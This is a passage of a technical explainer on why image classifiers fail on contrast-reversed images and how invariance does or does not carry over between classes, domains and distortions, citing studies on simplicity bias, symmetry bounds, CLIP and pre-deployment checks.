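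Removing the leftover weights would not be enough to make a network recognise reversed images. The response of −0.7 in the first example comes from a filter that works exactly as training shaped it. Reversal also changes an image both within the data's directions and outside them. In Melamed and colleagues' experiments, smaller starting weights made networks harder to fool with changes outside those directions, but had almost no effect on how easily changes within them fooled the networks.

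### The preference for simple features

Training also tends to settle on simple features when several would fit the data, which is known as simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it fully. A single threshold counts as one piece, and if the classes alternate along a line in k slabs, the boundary needs k − 1 pieces.

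For the two-pixel filter, let z be the right pixel minus the left. A rule for dark-to-light edges needs one threshold, such as z > 0.35, while a rule for edges of either polarity needs two, because it has to accept large positive and large negative values and reject those in between. By this measure the second rule is more complex, and it fits one-polarity data no better than the first.

Shah and colleagues found that networks strongly tended to rely on the simpler feature even when the complex one was equally informative. In one test, each image had an MNIST digit stacked with a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired 0s with cars and the other paired 1s with trucks, so either half was enough to identify the class. They then shuffled one half at a time between test images. Shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs did not affect it. In synthetic data,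 networks relied on the simple feature even when it could classify only 95% of examples correctly and the complex features could classify them all. Neither adversarial training nor combining several networks fixed this.

Later work has qualified these findings. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on the stacked images do learn the photographs, if the top ranks in a spectral analysis are taken as the most important features. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier demonstrations relied on semi-synthetic data because there was no general definition of a feature, and aims to supply one for networks with a single hidden layer. According to *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), recent research suggests that a network's use of a feature depends on how reliably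 the feature predicts the label as well as how easily the network can extract it.

One explanation is that a network relies more on the features it learns faster. The neural tangent kernel describes how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output. In the standard theory, the network learns each pattern independently, and the error in each shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue and t is training time. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, the second error is still at 63% of its starting value when the first has fallen to 1%. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, showed for linear networks that shortcuts arising from unequal group sizes have the larger eigenvalues and keep a large influence even after training. They found similar behaviour in a small ReLU network and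 in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A model p has a total cost of

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of examples, and D(p) is the average number of bits per label that the model wastes compared with perfect knowledge of the label probabilities. A simple model wins when N is small. A complex one takes over once its better predictions have paid for its longer description. If a brightness rule takes 100 bits and wastes half a bit per label, while a shape rule takes 2,100 bits and wastes none, the shape rule wins beyond 4,000 examples.

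In the tied set, brightness and shape both predict every label, so neither rule wastes any bits. The brightness rule takes fewer bits to specify, so under this formula it wins however large N becomes. When one polarity is absent, a shape rule for the remaining polarity predicts the training labels as well as a rule for both. If the one-polarity rule takes fewer bits to specify, as in the two-pixel example, it wins however many more dark-on-light digits are added. However, the number of bits each rule takes depends on the network's design, and a design could make the two-polarity rule the shorter one.

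Marty and colleagues tested their theory on coloured MNIST digits, controlling how well colour predicted the label. Networks switched between features in the order the formula predicts. They also describe a case where more data does harm. Each image carried a small watermark that revealed its source, and the sources differed in how colour related to the label. Using the watermarks meant memorising many arbitrary patterns, which is only worthwhile with enough examples. Past that point, the theory predicts a model that relies on the watermarks and may fail on images from a new source.

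### A network that must fail on reversed images

For one family of networks, the failure follows from symmetry alone. *Symmetry constrained machine learning* (Bergman, 2019) considers networks without biases whose units compute the tanh of a weighted sum. This function is odd, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). If we scale the pixels from −1 for black to +1 for white, reversing an image x gives −x. Every first-layer output then changes sign, so every second-layer output does too, and so on up to the class scores.

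The last step turns each score s into a probability by dividing exp(s) by its sum over all classes. Reversal turns exp(s) into exp(−s), which is 1/exp(s), so the most likely class becomes the least likely. For example, if three classes have scores of 2, 0 and −1, their probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. For the reversed image, the scores are −2, 0 and 1, and the probabilities are 4%, 26% and 71%.

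Whenever such a network classifies an image correctly, it must therefore misclassify the reversed image. If its accuracy is R on the originals and R′ on their negatives, then

R + R′ ≤ 1

With two classes, R′ is 1 − R, ignoring ties. With ten, R′ is the share of original images on which the network ranks the correct digit last. That share is usually tiny, so on reversed images, a good classifier of this type scores far below the 10% expected from guessing. Similar partial sign flips may help explain why Hosseini and Poovendran's network, which had a different design, also scored below 10% on reversed digits.

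Bergman tested the result on 8 × 8 pixel images of digits, using networks with hidden layers of 10 and 5 units. He also trained networks with biases, and networks whose inputs were products of two pixels instead of single pixels. These products don't change under reversal, because (−xᵢ)(−xⱼ) = xᵢxⱼ.

| Input features | Biases | Training polarity | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
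| Pixels | No | One | 0.84 | 0.001 |
| Pixels | No | Both | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Pixels | Yes | One | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Pixels | Yes | Both | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Squared pixels | No | One | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Squared pixels | Yes | One | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Products of neighbouring pixels | No | One | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Products of neighbouring pixels | Yes | One | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Products of randomly paired pixels | No | One | 0.81 | 0.81 |
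| Products of randomly paired pixels | Yes | One | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Leaving out the biases did no harm on ordinary digits, perhaps because the network can imitate a bias with one of its units. The images are mostly white, so a unit that adds up all the pixels and multiplies by a large weight outputs about 1 on every ordinary image. On reversed images it outputs about −1, so the imitation bias changes sign along with everything else.

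Training the bias-free network on both polarities reduced its accuracy to about chance, with 12% on one polarity and 9% on the other. Bergman had reasoned that a fully trained network might reach the limit, with 50% on each. The usual cross-entropy loss would explain the failure. On an original image whose correct class is y, the loss is log Σ exp(s) − s_y, summing over the classes. Reversing the image negates the scores, so the loss becomes log Σ exp(−s) + s_y. The s_y terms cancel when the two losses are added, so the combined loss doesn't depend on the correct answer. It is lowest when all ten scores are equal, which amounts to guessing.

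A network with biases can exceed the limit. After training on both polarities, it scored 0.68 and 0.69, which sum to 1.37. The proof allows this, although Bergman writes that the limit holds in all his experiments with plain pixels. When trained on only one polarity, the network scored 2% on reversed digits because nothing in its training data favoured learning to handle them, even though its biases made that possible.

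Squaring a pixel discards whether it was lighter or darker than mid-grey, so pure black and pure white both become 1. With squared pixels, accuracy fell to about 65%. The product of two neighbouring pixels is positive when both are light or both are dark and negative when they differ, so it marks the outlines of the digit. Products of randomly paired pixels worked almost as well, so most of the benefit comes from keeping relative signs and little from knowing which pixels are neighbours.

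These networks are very small, and 0.84 is a poor score for reading digits. The drop from 0.81 to 0.68 after training on both polarities may only reflect how little a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 units can learn, so it is weak evidence that adding reversed copies would lower a larger network's score. The proof is solid but covers few modern networks, since most have biases and ReLU is not an odd function. A pair of ReLU units can compute |z|, which is the same for z and −z.

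### Evidence from inside trained networks

Le and Kayal looked for polarity-independent edge detection in a 16-layer VGG network. They showed it random noise and edges in random colours at various angles, and measured how well each unit's output separated the edges from the noise. The best unit for each angle was right about 56% of the time in the first convolutional layer, about 60% in the second, and between 87% and 98% in the third. These figures are upper bounds, because they chose each unit's threshold using the test images. Only 18% of units reached 75%.

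They then built a first layer that ignores polarity. Each new unit subtracts the average from a patch, applies a filter to each colour channel, and adds up the absolute values of the results. The rest of the network stayed the same. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, sometimes randomly shifting the colours of the training images. The figures are averages over ten runs.

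| Training images and network | Ordinary | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard VGG | 82.8% | 32.7% |
| CIFAR-10, with edge units | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with shifted colours | 82.3% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with both | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, standard ResNet | 52.4% | 11.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, with edge units | 44.1% | 42.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, with shifted colours | 48.6% | 19.7% |
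| Tiny ImageNet, with both | 42.3% | 41.6% |

Le and Kayal removed nearly all of the loss on reversed images by replacing a single layer. This is the best evidence here that sign-sensitive responses in the first layer cause much of the failure, because they changed the responses and measured the effect. But the edge units also discard absolute colour, so the experiment doesn't separate reliance on polarity from reliance on hue. Accuracy on ordinary images dropped by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 on Tiny ImageNet. With shifted colours as well, the drop on CIFAR-10 was under 2 points.

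After training on shifted colours, early units in CIFAR-10 networks told edges from noise with 94% accuracy, up from 85%, but their responses to edges of different colours varied almost as much as before. Networks whose responses varied less were more accurate on reversed images (the correlation between variability and the change in accuracy was −0.96), but accuracy on those images did not track how well the units detected edges. Much of the correlation with variability probably comes from the difference between networks with and without the new units. It still suggests that a network can become good at finding edges while its later layers depend on which side is lighter.

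*Contrast inversion reveals hierarchical asymmetries of contrast processing*, a 2025 study, compared convolutional networks with the visual system of macaques. The researchers showed the monkeys colour images and their negatives while recording from areas that run from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage involved in recognising objects. Polarity (whether an image was the original or its negative) had little influence on responses in early areas and the most in the inferior temporal cortex. In the networks, the pattern was nearly the reverse. Polarity had a strong influence in the first layer and almost none in the intermediate layers, then regained some influence in later ones.

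The networks' first layer fits the two-pixel example, since each rectified filter responds to one sign of contrast. The weak influence in the middle layers agrees with Le and Kayal's finding that some third-layer units detect edges in almost any colour. But these layers must still carry polarity in some form, because later layers can't recover information that earlier ones have removed completely.

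The monkeys' results also fit the human ones in the previous section. Early responses that are similar for both polarities would help people read reversed traffic signs, and late responses that depend on polarity could be why they struggle with negatives of faces. If so, primates and networks both have high-level features tuned to the usual polarity, and they differ most clearly in their earliest stages.

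## Does variation seen in one part of the training data carry over to the rest?

Variation seen in one part of the training data carries over partly to the rest. Networks become most invariant to a nuisance variation in the classes and domains where it is common in the training data, and less so elsewhere. This matters because real datasets seldom lack a variation entirely. More often, only some of the data varies, as with the digits in the first section, where the 3s appear in both polarities and the 8s in only one.

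### From large classes to small ones

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, built training sets in which every class showed the same kind of variation, but some classes showed far more of it than others. They made three versions of Kuzushiji-49, a collection of small images of 49 handwritten Japanese characters on a black background, altering each image at random once per version. In the first they rotated the characters by any angle, in the second they replaced the black background with a random shade of grey, and in the third they thickened or thinned the strokes.

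They then deleted images so that the second-largest class had about a quarter as many as the largest, the third about a ninth, and so on down to a minimum of five. Each training set had 7,864 images, with 4,828 in the largest class, and by this rule about 20 of the 49 classes had only five. Some characters are harder to recognise than others, so they repeated everything with 30 random orderings of the classes from largest to smallest.

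To measure invariance, they compared the probabilities P that a network gave to the classes for an original image with the probabilities Q that it gave for an altered copy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(j) × ln(P(j) / Q(j))

where the sum runs over the classes j. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The average over many images and random alterations is the expected KL divergence, and a separate average for each class shows how invariant the network is on that class.

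Suppose a network shown a picture of a 3 gives a 90% probability to 3 and 10% to 8. On a slightly lighter background the probabilities become 80% and 20%, and the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.037. On a much lighter background they become 30% and 70%, and the divergence is 0.794. The average is about 0.42. The divergence is above zero for the first change even though the network's answer is still 3. A useless network that produced the same probabilities for every image would get zero, the best possible score, so the measure needs to be read alongside accuracy.

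For all three alterations, the divergence was higher on classes with fewer training examples. A network could recognise common characters at any angle and still fail to recognise a rotated example of a rare one, although rotation affects every character in the same way. Both a ResNet and a simpler convolutional network showed this pattern.

Small classes have fewer original character images and fewer alterations of them, so either could explain their lower invariance. To separate the two, Zhou and colleagues built datasets with exactly five original images in every class and made some classes bigger only by adding random alterations of those five. Invariance still fell as classes got smaller, so much of the effect comes from the number of alterations in a class. However, the bigger classes also appeared more often in training, which could contribute.

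Class frequency probably doesn't fully explain the trend, because the trend persisted under delayed resampling, a common remedy for unequal class sizes. This method trains normally at first and then samples every class equally often, here for the last 20 of 50 passes through the data. The networks became somewhat more invariant at a given class size, but the small classes still lagged. Resampling repeats the same five images with the same five backgrounds and adds no new ones.

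Of the three experiments, the background experiment is the closest to reversing intensity, but it changes the images much less. The new backgrounds ranged from 0 to 100 on a scale where white is 255, so they were never lighter than mid-grey. If invariance to moderately lighter backgrounds carries over poorly between classes, there is little reason to expect invariance to a full reversal to carry over better.

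### Learning the variation from the large classes

If the small classes lack examples of the variation, one remedy is to generate them. Developers can do this themselves when they know the variation and can program it, as with rotation. For variations that are hard to program, such as changes of scenery or weather, Zhou and colleagues trained a second network to imitate whatever variation the dataset contained, a method they call generative invariance transfer.

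The second network is an image-to-image translator called MUNIT. It takes an image and a random "style" vector and produces a new version of the image that depends on the vector. Its designers intended it to translate between two collections, such as sketches of handbags and photographs of them. Zhou and colleagues used the same collection for both, so it learned how images within that collection differ. They didn't give it class labels, which encourages it to learn changes that apply to all classes.

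The classifier then trains on a mixture of real and generated images. In each batch, the procedure picks a share of the images, typically half. If a picked image belongs to a class with fewer than a set number of examples, the translator replaces it with a new version and keeps the label. Larger classes keep their real images because they already show enough variation and the generated images are of lower quality.

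The table gives accuracy averaged over classes, so that each class counts equally. All the figures are for training with delayed resampling. The margin loss is a variant of the usual loss, designed for datasets with rare classes.

| Long-tailed dataset | Usual loss | Usual loss, with generated images | Margin loss | Margin loss, with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuzushiji, varied background | 42.2% | 50.0% | 54.1% | 58.9% |
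| Kuzushiji, varied strokes | 39.5% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 56.8% |
| German traffic signs | 64.5% | 75.2% | 77.3% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.3% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.0% | 42.7% | 43.2% | 44.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 17.0% | 17.4% | 20.5% | 22.0% |
| iNaturalist | 57.6% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 53.1% |

The gains are large on the characters and the traffic signs, and the network also became more evenly invariant across the Kuzushiji classes. But the 11-point gain on traffic signs overstates the improvement because it is measured against resampling alone, which had reduced accuracy from 68.9% with ordinary training to 64.5%. The gain over ordinary training is about 6 points. It also depended on leaving images of the larger classes unaltered. When the translator altered images of every class, accuracy was only 66.2%.

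On the varied backgrounds, generated images helped more than the real transformation did (50.0% against 44.2%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that the translator also learned natural differences between the characters, such as handwriting. If so, part of the gain did not come from varying the background. On the varied strokes, the real transformation was better, at 53.6%.

The method lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 4.5 points on iNaturalist, a collection of about 437,000 photographs of 8,142 species. These figures come from single training runs, but accuracy fell with every loss function tested. A translator that handles thousands of similar species may blur the details that distinguish them, so that the picture no longer matches its label. The experiments also left out rotation, because MUNIT-style networks had not been shown to learn it. On the two CIFAR datasets, RandAugment, a ready-made set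 of random alterations, did as well as the method or better with the usual loss, but not with the margin loss.

The experiments leave open why invariance stays tied to the classes that show it. Zhou and colleagues name this as a question for theory.

### Missing combinations of object and viewpoint

Variation carries over better when many classes each show a good part of it. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) arranged their training data as a grid, with a row for each object category and a column for each viewpoint. A network might train on one car model seen from the front and another seen from the side, then have to recognise the first model from the side.

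One of their datasets has 15,000 realistic computer-generated images of five car models, with the viewing angle divided into five ranges. Another has photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle from six angles. Two more are based on MNIST, and their "viewpoints" are nine positions or nine sizes of a digit. The networks had to predict both the category and the viewpoint.

The researchers first set aside one cell from each row and column of the grid for testing. They then trained networks on varying numbers of the remaining cells, keeping the total number of images fixed, so more cells meant fewer images in each. As the number of training cells grew, the task became harder and accuracy on new images from familiar cells fell somewhat, but accuracy on the missing combinations rose substantially. A further check ruled out the possibility that this rise came only from having training images with viewing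 angles closer to those in the test images.

The design of the network also mattered. Two separate networks, one for the category and one for the viewpoint, did much better on combinations missing from the training data than a single network whose layers served both tasks. The shared network did equally well or slightly better on combinations that were in the training data. Doubling its width made little difference, so the advantage of separate networks doesn't come from their greater size.

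Madan and colleagues looked for the reason in the final convolutional layer. They gave each neuron a score that is high if it responds to one category and does so from every viewpoint. Let â be the neuron's average activity for its preferred category and ā its average activity for the others, with all activities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its selectivity S and invariance I are

S = (â − ā) / (â + ā)

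I = 1 − (highest activity − lowest activity)

where the highest and lowest activities are those for the preferred category across viewpoints. The specialisation score is √(S × I). Neurons that prefer a viewpoint get the same score with the roles exchanged.

For example, a neuron might have activities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 for one car model from the five viewpoints, and 0.2 on average for other models. Its selectivity is 0.6, its invariance is 0.8, and its score is 0.69. A second neuron might have activities of 1.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for the same model, and 0.12 on average for the others. It is equally selective, but its invariance is only 0.1 and its score is 0.24. The second neuron identifies the car from two viewpoints and is of little use from the other three.

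The median score rose with the number of combinations in training and was higher in the separate networks, which matches the pattern in accuracy. Madan and colleagues conclude that specialised neurons make generalisation possible. This is plausible, but they measured the neurons without altering them, so specialisation could also be a by-product of whatever improves accuracy. They explain the separate networks' advantage by noting that neither network has to preserve information the other needs. A digit classifier is in a similar position because it doesn't have to report polarity and can discard that information.

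These results look more encouraging than those on small classes, but they concern an easier problem. In the fullest training sets, each car model appears from four of the five viewpoints, so the images of every model show that its identity doesn't depend on the angle. The smallest Kuzushiji classes show only five random backgrounds in total. Polarity is harder still, because the 8s in the partly covered set don't vary in polarity, so the network has to learn about it entirely from the other digits.

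### From one distortion to another

Training a network on several kinds of variation does little to help it handle a kind missing from the data. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks on distorted photographs of 16 kinds of object, such as dogs, clocks and trucks. The distortions included blur, low contrast, rotation and two kinds of noise. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turns a random share of the pixels black or white.

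Nine ResNet-50 networks were each trained on one kind of image. Each network did better than people on the distortion it was trained on. On other distortions, it sometimes did slightly better than a network trained on undistorted images and sometimes did worse. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did little better than chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two look much alike to a person.

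The researchers then trained two networks on every distortion except one. The first network's training data included salt-and-pepper noise but not uniform noise, and the second's included uniform noise but not salt-and-pepper noise. Both reached high accuracy on all eight kinds of image they had trained on. On the missing noise they scored between 11% and 14%, while a network trained on that noise scored over 70%. Training on eight other kinds of image, including a similar noise, therefore gave at most about an eighth of the improvement over guessing that training on the missing noise gave.

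People coped better with most of the distortions than three networks trained on ordinary photographs did. The comparison uses nearly 83,000 individual judgements made in a laboratory, where each picture appeared for a fifth of a second. For most distortions, five or six people took part. The participants had presumably never practised on most of these distortions, so broad carry-over is possible in principle. The researchers had no human data for salt-and-pepper noise and relied on informal comparison.

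In the car experiment, each missing combination joined two familiar parts. The training data included side views of other cars, whereas the network tested on uniform noise had no training images with that noise. A polarity missing from all the training data is like the noise. This is consistent with Hosseini and colleagues' finding that shifted and mirrored copies did not help their digit classifier with digits of reversed polarity. Researchers still use the 2018 images and networks. For example, *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) compares people's errors with those of these distortion-trained networks.

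### Does web-scale data close the gaps?

If networks fail because their training data lacks certain variations, a dataset large enough to include some of every kind might solve the problem. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, seemed to support this idea. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for a caption, and training brings the lists for matching pairs close together. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest. CLIP was much better at recognising objects in sketches and paintings than networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million images that are nearly all photographs. Many researchers took this as a sign that CLIP could generalise to new domains.

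But CLIP's training images come from the web, which is full of sketches and paintings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed such images from a training set to find out how much they mattered. They started with LAION-200M, about 200 million captioned web images without near-duplicates. They hand-labelled 19,000 of these images and 12,000 from test sets as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images are mostly photographs, with fine texture intact, and renditions are mostly drawings, paintings and graphics, with simplified texture.

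Classifiers trained on part of the labelled data sorted all of LAION-200M. A strict threshold, chosen for about 98% precision, kept 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. Renditions make up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, or nearly 14% under a looser threshold. For ImageNet, the figures are 0.4% and 1.2%.

The team then trained CLIP models from scratch, some on natural images only and others on equally large random samples of LAION-200M. Both kinds had about the same accuracy on natural test images. On most sets of renditions, the models trained only on natural images had about 40% of the accuracy of the others. This ratio hardly changed between training sets of 4 million and 57 million images.

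A random sample differs from the natural images by including ambiguous images as well as renditions. To isolate the effect of renditions, Mayilvahanan and colleagues replaced some of the 57 million natural images with renditions. The table shows accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training set of 57 million images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
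| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Swapping 13 million images more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point. This is strong evidence that CLIP's skill with renditions comes largely from training on them. The natural-only score may even be slightly too high, since at 98% precision about a million of the 57 million images in that training set might not be natural.

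The model's accuracy is still far above chance, which is under 1% with the hundreds of classes in these tests, so some of what it learned from photographs does carry over. Models that started with more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers had reached a more hopeful conclusion, because CLIP still did well after they removed training images that closely resembled the test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied their new classifiers to that reduced training set and found that at least 6.4% of it still consisted of renditions, so removing the close matches had not removed the domain they belonged to. Leaked test questions are a separate problem, and a benchmark without them can still test only familiar domains. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*,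 Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained vision-language models on benchmark data and found that these models failed when the images changed in controlled ways.

### When other domains help

Web data contains many domains, so a model might learn from paintings and clip art how to handle sketches. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this with much smaller training sets that they could fully control. They started with captioned, mostly natural images and added pictures from DomainNet, which has 345 object classes, in five styles (clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles). Each test used 15 classes in one of the styles, with all 345 classes as possible answers.

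For each style, the experiment compared four CLIP models. The first was trained only on natural images, and the second on natural images and the four other styles. The third model's training data also included 330 other classes in the tested style, but not the 15 test classes in that style. The fourth model's data included those 15 classes as well, so its score gives an idea of the best achievable. The training sets for any one style were similar in size, and the figures are averages over three runs.

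| Style tested | Natural images only | With the four other styles | Also with 330 other classes in this style | Also with the 15 test classes in this style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 20.3% | 27.4% | 27.6% | 36.6% |
| Infographics | 11.8% | 13.6% | 12.7% | 18.8% |
| Paintings | 34.1% | 33.8% | 34.6% | 41.8% |
| Doodles | 0.8% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 51.5% |
| Sketches | 19.5% | 30.1% | 28.1% | 44.3% |

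The other styles closed a little over 40% of the gap between the first column and the last for sketches and clip art, about a quarter for infographics, 8% for doodles and none for paintings. Which styles the data contains matters as much as how many. Clip art and paintings helped most with recognising sketches, while infographics and doodles helped little or did slight harm.

The fourth column shows a more surprising result. Training on sketches of 330 classes gave no improvement on sketches of the other 15, and Kempf and colleagues report that it often did slightly worse than leaving sketches out. Most of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs, so it is safer to read them as no improvement than as a decline, except for doodles, where the drop is clearer. The additional classes helped a little when the base was a larger set of web images.

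The researchers suspected that the model was learning a shortcut. If all sketches in training belong to 330 classes, a model can learn that a sketch always belongs to one of them, which makes it less likely to choose any of the other 15. This is like learning from the partly covered digit set that light on dark means 3. To test the idea, they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers. Accuracy on the 15 test classes rose from 28.1% to 36.9%.

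This closes about 70% of the gap for sketches, so experience of a style carries over between classes once the model can no longer rely on the familiar classes. Some of the gain may come from differences in style or variety, since the new sketches came from a different dataset. But in a follow-up, Kempf and colleagues kept the new sketches and removed the original classes step by step, and accuracy rose at nearly every step, which supports the shortcut explanation. Ordinary classifiers, trained on labels instead of captions, had the same problem.

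Adding reversed images for only some classes could teach the network to associate reversal with those classes. The sketch experiment suggests that this would do the most harm when classes with reversed images are easily confused with classes without them, as 3 and 8 are.

### Shared and separate features

The doodle results show that a model can learn to recognise objects in one style without connecting that style to any other. Models trained on the four other styles and on doodles of 330 classes correctly classified 50.7% of new doodles from those classes, so doodles are evidently recognisable. They correctly classified only 1.7% of doodles from the other 15 classes, even though they had learned those 15 objects in every other style.

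Half of the training captions for DomainNet images named the style, as in "a doodle of a lion", so the captions might have encouraged the model to represent doodles differently from other images. Kempf and colleagues trained another model with captions that never mentioned the style. Its final representations of doodles moved closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the 15 classes fell to 0.7%.

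The team then compared the layers before the final one by finding the neurons that contributed most to recognising each class and tracing which earlier neurons fed them. For doodles, these neurons and their connections overlapped less with those for the other styles. On a measure of similarity between the connection patterns, doodles scored 0.218 and the other styles 0.268 on average. The model seems to process doodles through a partly separate set of neurons and connections, which cannot use what the model learned about lions from other styles.

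Kempf and colleagues broke the models' final representations into simpler features and checked how many of the most important features for a class were the same in two styles. Models generalised better where this overlap was greater. Adding other styles to the training data raised the overlap by about 7 percentage points for clip art and 4 for sketches. The link between overlap and generalisation is a correlation, like the one for Madan and colleagues' neurons. Doodles may share few features with other styles because they look so different, and the experiment did not force a model to share more.

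A similar split is possible for polarity. Suppose a network trains on every digit in the original polarity but only some digits in reverse. If it builds separate routes for dark and light strokes, it could read those digits perfectly in either polarity and still fail on the others when they are reversed, because the route for reversed strokes never learned them.

### Generalisation or exposure?

Large models may do well on unusual images because their varied training taught them features that work in new domains, or because their training data already included those domains. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) leans towards the second explanation. It argues that models trained on web-scale data have probably already seen most existing test domains, so they need harder tests.

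The CLIP experiments support both explanations, but suggest that exposure explains more of the accuracy on renditions, which fell by more than half when training included none. Kempf and colleagues' results with their largest base dataset, about ten million web images, also suggest that exposure matters. Without any added styles, a model trained on this dataset recognised 48.3% of the sketches, compared with 19.6% for a model trained on the base of mostly natural images. Adding the four other styles raised accuracy by only 3 points with the web images and by 12 with the mostly natural ones. The researchers note that the larger dataset already contains many sketches and clip art images. It is also about twenty times bigger, so exposure may not explain the whole difference.

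The evidence that variation carries over comes from how much the remaining data helped after the removals. Training on photographs alone gave models some useful ability with renditions, and training on a mixture of other styles helped with clip art and sketches. Neither study found that the remaining data made up for missing examples of the domain itself.

It is uncertain how far this applies to the models of 2026. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result to hold at larger scales, because the accuracy ratio stayed at about 0.4 while the data grew fourteenfold. But current vision-language models are much larger than the CLIP models in either study and train on far more varied material, so the ratio may not hold for them. The ten-point loss under colour inversion in the second section has two possible explanations: those models may have learned a partial invariance from other changes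 of colour, or they may have trained on some negatives. Researchers could test this by repeating the rendition experiment for polarity, training one model on web images after a classifier had removed the negatives and dark screens, and another on an equally large sample that kept them.

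## How can missing variations be found before deployment?

A developer can find many missing variations by listing the ways inputs may vary in use, then checking the training data and the network against that list. The developer counts the training examples that show each variation, compares the network's answers before and after transforming held-out inputs, tests the network on data from an independent source, and inspects what it relies on. These checks work well for variations that are easy to name and simulate, such as reversed intensity, but much less well for variations nobody has thought of.

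### List the variations and count them

Developers can list the variations a network is likely to meet, starting with those from the sensor. A camera's images vary with lighting, exposure, focus and noise, and a thermal camera or a different scanner setting can swap light and dark. File formats differ in resolution, compression and the order of the colour channels. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, has a field that records whether the lowest pixel value means black or white, and software that ignores this field will read some images as negatives. Users add more variations when they photograph chalkboards, hold their phones sideways or switch on dark mode. For each variation, the developer notes the likely range and whether the correct answer stays the same across it.

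Some teams start from such a list before collecting any images. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives the example of PIQ23, a set of portraits whose creators controlled for lighting, age, skin tone, gender and distance from the lens. A developer who inherits a dataset can count only the variations that someone recorded or that software can measure. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, note that most public chest X-ray datasets do not document exposure settings or image processing. Polarity is easier to recover. In digit images, for example, the border's average brightness shows whether the background is light or dark.

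The developer should count combinations as well as single variations. Suppose the list has ten variations with two values each, and the training set has 1,000 images of ten digits. Counting each variation within each digit gives 200 cells, averaging 50 images each. Counting every pair of variations within each digit gives 1,800 cells, averaging 25 images each. Counting all ten variations together within each digit gives 10,240 cells, so most would be empty. It is therefore reasonable to stop at pairs.

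In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) created a gap in the training data that shows only when input features are counted in pairs. Their networks had to add two digits from 0 to 3 shown side by side, and 90% of the images with two 1s were red. Counting how often each left digit appears with each colour would expose the gap, but counting colours within each sum would not, because 0 + 2 and 2 + 0 also make 2 and those images were not red. In the remaining 10% of images with two 1s, the networks recognised both digits and the lack of red, but still got the sum wrong.

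A low count of a variation in the training data suggests that a network may do badly on it, but doesn't measure how badly. Rafferty and Rajan compared patient groups using AUROC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random image with a condition than to one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. In PadChest, a Spanish dataset, the AUROC is 0.682 for patients under 40, who make up 6.3% of the images, and 0.966 for patients aged 40 to 64. This fits the researchers' conclusion that performance follows each group's share of the data. But the AUROC is only 0.824 for patients over 65, who make up 63% of the images, and it is lower for women, who make up 53%, than for men (0.913 against 0.958), so some groups may be harder to diagnose.

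### Transform held-out images and compare the answers

In a paired transformation test, the developer applies one transformation from the list to each held-out image and records the network's answers before and after. Suppose 1,000 digits give these results:

| | Right when reversed | Wrong when reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 400 | 560 |
| Wrong on the original | 10 | 30 |

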